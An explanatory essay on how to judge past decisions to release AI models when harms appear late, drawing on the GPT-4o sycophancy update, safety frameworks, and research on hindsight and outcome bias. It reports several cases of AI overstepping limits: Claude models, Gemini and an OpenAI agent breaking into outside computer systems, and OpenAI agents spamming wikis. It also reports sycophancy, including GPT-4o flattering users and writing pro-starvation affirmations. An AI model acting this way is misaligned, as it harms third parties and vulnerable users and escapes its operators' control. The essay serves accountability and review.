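# Judging past decisions to deploy AI systems when harms surface slowly

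## What is a safety sign-off, and why does the verdict on it come late?

A safety sign-off is the recorded decision that an AI model is safe enough to release, update or keep in service. The developer's own staff make it on the evidence they have at the time. A retrospective review later examines whether they had good grounds and what they missed. This review can come late because some harms take months to develop, while others happen within hours but are recorded in logs that nobody opens for months. By the time anyone understands what went wrong, the developer has often released several newer models.

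*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, risk identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A sign-off belongs to evaluation, which includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable. To keep its survey manageable, the paper leaves out monitoring and review, the stage in which a developer would learn whether it had decided well.

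### One release, step by step

In May 2025, OpenAI described in some detail how it prepares a release. It did so after an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had begun to withdraw four days after launch. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the process starts with a candidate, an existing model that has had a further round of training. Staff run the candidate through offline evaluations, which are stored sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality that involve no real users. Experienced employees also hold long conversations with it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch what automated tests miss.

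Safety evaluations are a separate check, and a bad result can block the release. In 2025 they mostly measured whether a malicious user could use the model to cause direct harm, and how it answered people who asked about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. For its most capable models, it added tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

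A candidate that passes goes to a small number of users in an A/B test. OpenAI compares these users with everyone else on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. Someone then decides whether to release the model. In April 2025 the offline evaluations looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the process measured sycophancy. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April and watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the older version.

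Much of this evidence concerns single answers. For example, a thumbs-up records what a user thought of a reply soon after reading it, so it cannot show how six months of such replies affect the user.

The first release is also only one of several sign-offs for a model. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining smaller training changes, and concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Keeping a model in service after complaints is also a decision, and a company can make it by default, without writing anything down.

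Internal use of a model also needs approval. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a stated goal covering this for most of 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers its safety rules, could let staff use a new model temporarily before the company had finished auditing it for misbehaviour. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company then had to complete the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". One model can therefore receive several sign-offs before its public release, each based on different evidence.

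### The documents around the decision

A developer's safety framework sets out in advance which dangers it will test for and what must be in place at each level of danger. A threshold is a level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before such a model is released. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

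Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions under which they would halt a deployment. The dangers these frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Sycophancy is not among them, so the GPT-4o update could go badly wrong without coming near a threshold.

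A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, covers many topics, including the model's safeguards, its honesty, its effect on users' wellbeing, its capacity for sabotage and its ability to tell when it is being tested. For a later reviewer, a system card is the best public record of what the developer had measured by release. But Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of these cards as uneven. OpenAI issued them for big new launches, but for the GPT-4o update it published release notes that it later judged too thin.

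In a risk report, the developer goes further than in a system card and argues from the test results, and from whatever else it knows, to a conclusion about how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is structured as a chain of claims. One is about what to expect of the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. Others are that the tests found no dangerous, coherent goals in the model and that the model could not have undermined those tests. This structure lets a reviewer later ask which claim failed.

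### Four lags

Four separate delays can stand between a sign-off and a fair judgment of it.

Onset lag is the time until the harm occurs. OpenAI saw emotional over-reliance as one of the dangers of a sycophantic model. This harm, if it occurs at all, takes weeks or months of use to develop, so reviewers cannot observe it on the day of the sign-off.

Detection lag is the time between an incident and its discovery. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computer systems during a hacking exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercise connected to the open internet. Anthropic found the incident in August, about seven months later, and described it in an assessment that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, appeared on 9 September. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the transcript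 (the stored record of what the model was told, wrote and did) already existed when it signed off.

A few weeks without a major incident is weak evidence that a model is safe when incidents can take seven months to discover. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers added that they would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. At the time, the January incident had not yet been discovered. Its discovery does not refute their remark, which was about public use, because the incident occurred in a test without the usual safeguards.

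Attribution lag is the time until someone establishes the cause. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three similar break-ins by other Claude models. It described them as closer to operational failures, saying the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, after re-running the models from points in the old transcripts, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had leaned towards the conclusion that let them continue. Isolating the test network would be enough if it were the whole cause, but if the models' dispositions contributed, the developer has to change how it trains them. The September account is still incomplete because Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training.

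Disclosure lag is the time until outsiders hear of an incident. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test by the security firm Irregular. Irregular told Google in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the matter required public disclosure. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, only after a newspaper had the story. The public therefore learned of them about seven weeks after Google did.

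Several of these delays can follow one another in a single case. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task on a computer by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August or earlier. OpenAI wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened the message the next afternoon. The government announced the breach on 24 September. Detection therefore took up to 54 days, OpenAI took at least another 29 to notify the agency, and the public learned of the breach 14 days after that. The government's own systems had also missed the intrusion,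 and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an inquiry would examine why.

### Slow harms and unnoticed quick ones

Emotional dependence surfaces late because it takes long exposure to develop, whereas the January break-in surfaced late because nobody looked for it. Each run in the four Claude incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours, so the damage was complete within a day or two and then went unnoticed for the rest of the seven months.

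The two cases differ in whether someone who read every record the developer held one week after the event would have found the harm. In the January incident, that person would have found it, so the remedy is to search more records sooner and to monitor runs while they happen. A longer trial before release would only have produced more unread transcripts. Dependence would not have shown up in those records, so searching the logs faster would not help. The developer has to follow the same users over time or find an early measurement that can reliably stand in for the later harm.

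Only some of the problems with sycophancy are visible early. A flattering answer can be seen in the first conversation, which is why OpenAI could see the fault within three days, but any effects of months of flattery on a person cannot be seen that soon.

### The dates

In another case, the signal came from outside the developer. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began to use public wikis as message boards. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, they posted test links on 11 May, and a human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June. The agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after a news agency exposed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

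| Case | Sign-off or event | First signal to a person | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Before 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Full account 2 May 2025 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | None known before August 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Gemini in Irregular's test | May 2026 | By late July 2026 | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 |
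| OpenAI agents on wikis | From 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Presumably by 22 June 2026 | Acknowledged 5 September 2026 |
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | None known before August 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

The 2026 cases took between 97 days (Medicare) and roughly eight months (Claude) to go from event to disclosure. GPT-4o took about a week, and it is the only one of the five cases in which the fault was visible in ordinary conversations with users. The table probably makes the developers look better than they should, because it includes only cases that someone has found.

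### How many models later?

Whether a delay of a few months is long depends on how fast new models arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. In a July 2026 analysis, it counted 17 models that had held the top score since February 2024. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, the top-scoring model typically changes three or four times during a six-month delay in the verdict, about twice during a three-month delay and about seven times during a one-year delay.

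The mean lead is similar in length to the median, which alone could have obscured a few long leads. The lead changed 16 times in the 784 days between Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, or once every 49 days on average. Epoch counts models from any company and treats even a tiny difference in score as a change of leader, so the figure describes the pace of the whole field.

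The count is similar for a single company. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and within six months it had also released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, not counting their smaller and larger variants. Opus 4.6 itself came out after the January incident, and by 9 June, with the incident still undiscovered, Anthropic had also released Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

An older model sometimes stays in service after a newer one is released, so a late verdict can still affect whether to keep the older model running. It comes too late for the newer models, because the developer has already signed them off without it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* includes experience with prior models as part of its first claim. In such an argument, an undiscovered failure looks the same as a clean record, so the missing verdict can even count in the newer models' favour.

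## What would it mean for a past sign-off to have been right?

A sign-off is a decision under uncertainty, so both careful and careless ones can end well or badly. Suppose a developer has good reasons to accept a 1% chance of serious harm on each release. Over a hundred such releases, it has about a 63% chance of seeing serious harm at least once. If one release does cause serious harm, its sign-off may have been no worse than the other ninety-nine.

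Decisions and outcomes can combine in four ways. The examples here are invented.

| | No serious harm follows | Serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | A developer tests a chatbot for every fault that its earlier models had, fixes two of them and releases it to 1% of users first. A year of follow-up finds nothing serious. | The developer does all of this. Four months later an attacker invents a way round the safeguards that no researcher had described at the time of release. |
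| Unsound decision | To meet a launch date, a developer skips its tests of whether a coding model can break into computer systems. The model happens to be too weak to do so. | Two testers report that a chatbot encourages delusions in distressed users. Managers release it without looking into the reports, and some users come to harm. |

Careless decisions that end well are easy to overlook because, as Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, people rarely set up an inquiry into a decision that worked. When harms surface slowly, a release can also move from the left column to the right a year later, although nothing about the decision has changed.

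### A test in three parts

To judge a sign-off apart from its outcome, a reviewer can ask three questions:

1. What did the deciders know when they signed off?
2. What else could they have learned at reasonable cost?
3. On all of that evidence, was the release acceptable, given its benefits and the alternatives?

The deciders' knowledge includes test results, complaints and staff warnings, while what they could have learned includes the results of tests they did not run and the contents of logs they did not read. Anthropic's transcript of the January break-in was one such unread log. Whether the company could have learned of the incident with reasonable effort before it released Claude Opus 4.6 depends on how much work it would have taken to search the transcripts for contact with outside systems.

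American negligence law has a similar standard. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski explain that a court must judge precautions by what the defendant should have known at the time, not by what people learned later. That includes more than the defendant actually knew, so a defendant cannot escape liability just by failing to look.

For the third question, the reviewer compares expected losses. The deciders had several options, such as releasing the model, releasing it to fewer users or delaying it for more tests. For each option *a*, the expected loss is:

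L(a) = p(a) × H(a) + C(a)

- p(a) is the probability that the option leads to serious harm, judged on the evidence that the deciders had or could reasonably have obtained.
- H(a) is the size of that harm if it happens.
- C(a) is what the option costs whether or not harm follows, including the benefits that users go without during a delay. It has to be in the same units as H(a).

The release was acceptable if its expected loss was no greater than that of any alternative available at the time.

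Suppose a release carried a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and had no other downside, so its expected loss was 20 units. Delaying it a month for more testing would have halved the chance of harm but deprived users of 5 units of benefit, for an expected loss of 10 + 5 = 15. The release was therefore a mistake, even if the model never hurts anyone. If the delay had deprived users of 12 units instead, its expected loss would have been 22, and releasing would have been right even if harm followed.

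Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but a reviewer often needs to know only whether they were above or below a threshold. If a delay meant a loss of 5 units, delaying was better whenever the chance of harm from release exceeded 1%, so the reviewer doesn't need to settle whether the chance was 2% or 4%.

For slow harms, H(a) also depends on monitoring. The damage grows with the number of users and the time before someone notices the problem and withdraws the model. A developer that would take a year to notice should have used a larger H(a) than one that would take a week. Delaying deployment also has risks, because the older model that stays in service may have faults.

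If a precaution would eliminate the risk, the comparison reduces to a rule that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. Under this rule, a defendant is liable for skipping a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of injury, P, multiplied by the size of the injury, L. Kamin and Rachlinski describe this as the fundamental account of reasonable care in treatises on the subject.

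One objection to this approach is that it adds up gains and losses across different people. A reviewer who thinks convenience for millions of users cannot make up for serious injury to a few can also set a maximum for p(a) that applies regardless of the benefits.

### What knowing the outcome does to reviewers

A reviewer who knows that harm occurred is prone to two errors. Hindsight bias makes the harm look more predictable than it was, so the reviewer sets the probability of harm, p(a), too high. Outcome bias makes the reviewer think less of the decision even when they know that probability exactly.

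In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more, while each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, the average estimate for an outcome was higher among students who had read that it happened, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

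Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The average gap was still 9.2 points, and the small drop could have been due to chance. When 94 more students tried to guess the answers of people who had not known the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who did not know the result rated it 4.3. Similarly, one uneasy comment among hundreds of testers' notes can look like the vital clue once a reviewer knows what went wrong.

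Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. The evidence for hindsight bias comes more from the wider literature. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites two meta-analyses, of 122 and 95 studies, and treats the bias as significant but far from decisive in every case.

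Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling participants the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, although their own ratings showed the bias.

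In another of their experiments, the bias worked against the better decision-maker. The 111 participants imagined a classmate drawing cards from two decks, one ordinary and the other with an unknown mix of colours. Each red card won $20 for both the classmate and the participant. In two versions of the story, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, than after a red card. Yet when the classmate won, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

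Because the first experiment was so small, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts judging work in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases of patient injury. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Reviewers of AI releases may likewise judge a sign-off that led to a death more harshly than an identical one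 that led to complaints.

A retrospective review has to judge whether someone should have taken a precaution, and Kamin and Rachlinski tested this kind of judgment with 76 Stanford students. In one version of the experiment, a city was deciding whether to pay $100,000 a year for a drawbridge operator in winter, to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The students were to recommend hiring the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. In the other versions, the city had not hired anyone, a flood had occurred, and the students acted as jurors. Only 24% of the students deciding before a flood wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of those judging after one held the city liable for not doing so.

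In one version of the trial, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have gone. This made almost no difference, with 56% finding the city liable compared with 58% without the warning.

The experiment is limited because the students did not deliberate as a jury would, and because a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski also accept that the students looking ahead may have been wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, so the gap between the two groups does not show which estimate was right. A developer's staff could be too optimistic before a release, and its reviewers could also be too harsh afterwards.

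### Outcome-blind review

Since warnings do so little, a better remedy is to keep the outcome from the reviewers. For diagnostic errors, AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, recommends that an independent panel assess the process of care without learning what happened to the patient. An AI developer could likewise give reviewers the file as it stood on the day of the sign-off and ask whether they would have approved the release.

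Hiding the outcome from reviewers is difficult when the case is famous. Anyone who follows the field would recognise the file on the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Even with an obscure model, reviewers may guess from the request for a review that something went wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski raise a similar problem with splitting a trial into stages, since jurors could hardly avoid knowing that an accident had happened.

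Including sign-offs that turned out well makes it harder for reviewers to guess which releases led to harm. For each release that did, the organiser could add several from the same period with no known harm, and remove the models' names from all of them. The comparison also shows how much weight a warning sign deserved. If testers had also felt uneasy about half of the models with no known harm, their unease about the harmful one was weak evidence. Reviewers may also find that some of the apparently successful sign-offs were careless, which they would miss if they looked only at failures.

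Reviewers should work from records made at the time, because people's memories change once they know the result. Interviews with the people who signed off a model can help explain those records but can't replace them. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their predictions, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

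Whoever assembles the file can introduce the same bias by picking documents that now look important. To avoid this, they can use a fixed list of document types and a cut-off date for every release in the batch.

Before giving a verdict, reviewers can also write down reasons the release might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the experiments that did reduce hindsight bias, people had to state such reasons, whereas their own jurors only had to think about them. They know of no technique that removes the bias completely.

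### When the outcome is evidence

Reviewers who never learn the outcome lose useful information. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, ask when judging a decision by its result is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron argued that research had not shown such judgments to be biased.

Baron and Hershey explained in 1988 why an outcome can matter when judging a decision. The participants in their experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but real reviewers seldom do. When reviewers lack some of that information, a bad outcome is a reason to suspect that the odds were worse than the deciders claim. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when deciders have a motive to mislead reviewers about what they knew.

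In a court case discussed in *Hindsight Evidence*, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges thought the fact that he was unarmed was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide what movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Similarly, a harm that appears after release cannot have been part of the developer's evidence, but it can help a reviewer judge whether the tests were as thorough as the developer says.

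Lipshitz objects that Hershey and Baron's argument is a probabilistic form of the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. Here the fallacy would be to argue that because bad decisions cause bad outcomes and this outcome was bad, the decision was bad. The inference does fail if the reviewer ignores how often good decisions end badly, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, takes that into account.

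In an invented example, a developer's review process is either sound, with a 1% chance of serious harm per release, or unsound, with a 10% chance. Before the release, an outside reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the process is unsound. In 1,000 cases like this, 200 releases would come from unsound processes and cause 20 serious harms, while 800 would come from sound processes and cause 8. Of the 28 harmful releases, 20, or about 71%, would come from unsound processes.

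| What the reviewer learns | Chance of this if the process is sound | Chance of this if it is unsound | Revised probability that it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm occurred | 1% | 10% | About 71% |
| No serious harm occurred | 99% | 90% | About 18.5% |
| No harm has surfaced, at a time when a fifth of harms would have | 99.8% | 98% | About 19.7% |

A harm is strong evidence here because it is ten times as likely under an unsound process as under a sound one. Nine out of ten releases from an unsound process also go well, so the absence of harm is only weak evidence. If no harm has been reported soon after release, that hardly changes the estimated chance that the process is unsound. To bring that chance below 5%, the reviewer would need 17 releases in a row that certainly caused no serious harm, or 86 in a row with no serious harm reported soon after release.

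These figures depend heavily on how much an unsound process raises the risk of harm. If it only doubled the risk, from 1% to 2%, a harm would raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the process was unsound to only 33%. Even in the original example, about 29% of harmful releases came from a sound process. A harm is therefore a good reason to read the file, but it isn't enough to judge the process without reading it.

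Reviewers can combine the two approaches by recording one verdict before they learn the outcome and another after. If the second verdict is harsher, they should say which missing fact the outcome made them suspect. If they already had all the evidence that the decision-makers had or could reasonably have obtained, the outcome gives them no reason to change their verdict on the decision. It can still change their estimate of the risk for the next release.

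### Can a developer avoid blame by not testing?

If reviewers asked only what the deciders knew, a developer could protect itself by not testing for a harm. It would even look better than a more careful rival whose tests had put more risks on record. Asking what the deciders could have learned removes this advantage, because reviewers then also consider the tests the developer skipped.

A developer should have run any test that cost less than p × d × H, provided it could cheaply fix any fault the test found. Here p is the chance that the fault exists and would cause the harm, d is the chance that the test would find it, and H is the size of the harm. For example, with a 2% chance of a harm worth 1,000 units and a test that would catch the fault half the time, the test is worth up to 10 units. A developer that skipped it to save 1 unit acted unreasonably, even if the model turned out not to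 have the fault.

Hindsight bias can return here, because the test that would have caught a harm looks obvious afterwards. Suppose the 2% chance had been spread evenly over forty harms, each needing its own test at a cost of 1 unit. Each test would then have been worth only 0.25 units, so skipping all forty would have been reasonable. A reviewer can fault the developer for missing a particular test only if there was a reason at the time to single it out, such as an earlier incident, published research or a warning from staff. Reviewers have to judge OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025 by the same standard.

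Reviewers who don't know the outcome can also read the file and list the tests they would have demanded before release. If most of them name the missing test, the developer has little excuse for omitting it, but if hardly any do, the omission was probably reasonable.

Some slow harms would have escaped every test the developer could practically have run. In those cases, the developer could not have known about the harm, but it did know that its tests could not detect harms of that kind, and its estimate of p should have allowed for that.

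A developer could also try to hide what it knew by keeping few records. Reviewers would then have to rely more on the outcome. In the invented example, a single serious harm would leave them 71% confident that the process was unsound, and they would have no records that might lead them to revise that judgment.

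## Was it right to release GPT-4o and to keep it in service?

OpenAI made four decisions about GPT-4o that a reviewer can judge separately: launching it in ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, releasing the sycophantic update of April 2025, restoring the earlier version a few days later, and then keeping the model available in ChatGPT until February 2026. The April update fails the three-part test on evidence that OpenAI published. The other decisions are harder to judge because the most serious harms that people blame on GPT-4o came after weeks or months of conversation, and nobody has yet proved what caused them.

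### The launch in May 2024

Families suing OpenAI say it rushed GPT-4o out. In complaints filed in November 2025, their lawyers allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned when Google would present its Gemini model and had GPT-4o released the day before, on 13 May. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to meet that date.

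Part of this account predates the lawsuits. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had about a week for the tests, and a member of the team responsible conceded that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The disputed tests checked for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A reviewer could fault OpenAI for rushing them, but several more weeks of the same tests would not have shown whether people come to depend on a chatbot after six months of daily conversation.

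OpenAI did see that danger early. Its system card for GPT-4o, published on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch, has a passage on emotional reliance. Some early testers had written to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study how such effects develop over longer periods. It also warned that users might come to need less human contact. It is unclear how much of this the company knew when it launched the model on 13 May, since outside testers kept working into June.

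No test could have measured the effects of a year's use before anyone had used the model for a year. A trial of a few weeks was possible, and OpenAI and MIT researchers published one in March 2025, ten months after launch. OpenAI could also have tracked its heaviest users from the first day, which would have cost little and reduced the damage from any slow harm by revealing it sooner. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in a post on 2 May 2025, about a year after launch, that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for approving new versions.

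Launching GPT-4o was therefore probably defensible as far as slow harms are concerned, because the model was useful and the evidence of danger was weak at the time. It is harder to defend OpenAI's failure to connect a risk it had named in August 2024 to any later decision about the model.

### How the April update went wrong

The same post explains how OpenAI made the model sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI chooses how to weight them.

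For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The company made other changes too, including better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

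An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose two signals each score a candid answer and a flattering one, and training favours the answer with the higher total.

| | Primary signal | User ratings | Total with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

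Training favours candour with the first pair of weights and flattery with the second, although the scores of both answers stay the same. A developer that checks each signal separately would find nothing wrong.

The results could be dangerous as well as irritating. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and it wrote them.

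OpenAI's trial with real users was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. The model would have scored well whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering, so the good result was weak evidence of either. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a fitting definition, in which a sycophantic model exploits "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without improving its answers.

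The trial was also too short to show how a relationship with the chatbot develops. In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

### Was "the wrong call" wrong at the time?

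Before the release, the update had done well in tests and user trials, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the trial users and released the update. In its post of 2 May, it wrote that this had been "the wrong call", because the testers had been "hinting at something important".

OpenAI wrote this after it knew how the release had turned out, so hindsight may have made the testers' remarks seem more significant than they were. Some of those testers were worried about the change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI has not said how many other GPT-4o updates made testers uneasy but led to no harm, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the remarks deserved.

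The case against the release is stronger if it rests on the missing test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its approval process, although it had several reasons to want one:

- Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".
- The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.
- Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.
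- The update itself gave users' approval a larger part in training.

These reasons were available before the release, so faulting OpenAI for the missing test does not depend on hindsight. OpenAI could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan or states a false belief, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed. The testers' unease was a good reason to spend some days on this.

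Users would have lost little by waiting, because the previous version was working and OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle". A serious fault, however, would reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so even if one was unlikely, delaying the release for more tests had the lower expected loss. OpenAI's judgment of its own decision was therefore correct, given what it knew or could easily have learned. The company promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking future releases. The section on what a developer can do when the verdict will come too late discusses this promise.

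### Restoring the earlier version

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message, as a quick way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

Restoring the older version of GPT-4o was the right choice that Monday. OpenAI could instead have kept the update with its repaired instructions, or withdrawn GPT-4o altogether. Keeping the update would have meant relying on an untested patch to a version that OpenAI did not yet understand. Withdrawing the model would have disrupted the work of a great many people at a day's notice, when the public had no evidence that the older version was dangerous.

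However, the rollback restored an earlier version of the same model. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced", meaning more balanced than those of the bad update. OpenAI had no sycophancy tests in its approval process when it released either version. The rollback therefore returned users to whatever level of risk they had faced on 23 April.

OpenAI also wrote that week that it had learned people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its process for future launches. The change in use was a good reason to run those tests on the restored version too, and to test it in conversations as long as those that troubled users actually have. A reviewer of this decision would most need a record of whether OpenAI ran the sycophancy tests on that version and what it found.

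### The failure that took months to surface

Users and OpenAI noticed the April update's flattery within three days. If the plaintiffs are right, the deaths and breakdowns that later led to lawsuits resulted from a different failure, since none of the events below happened during the roughly five days the update was in service.

| Person | What happened, and when | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Died by suicide on 11 April 2025 | Two weeks before the update |
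| Sam Nelson, 19 | Received the drug advice at issue on 31 May 2025, and died of an overdose | A month after the rollback |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | Died by suicide on 2 July 2025 | Two months after the rollback |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Died by suicide on 22 April 2026, after three months of conversations | Two months after GPT-4o's retirement |

Raine's parents filed the first of these suits on 26 August 2025. They accused OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They pointed out that OpenAI could automatically block conversations, and did so when users asked for copyrighted material, but had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm.

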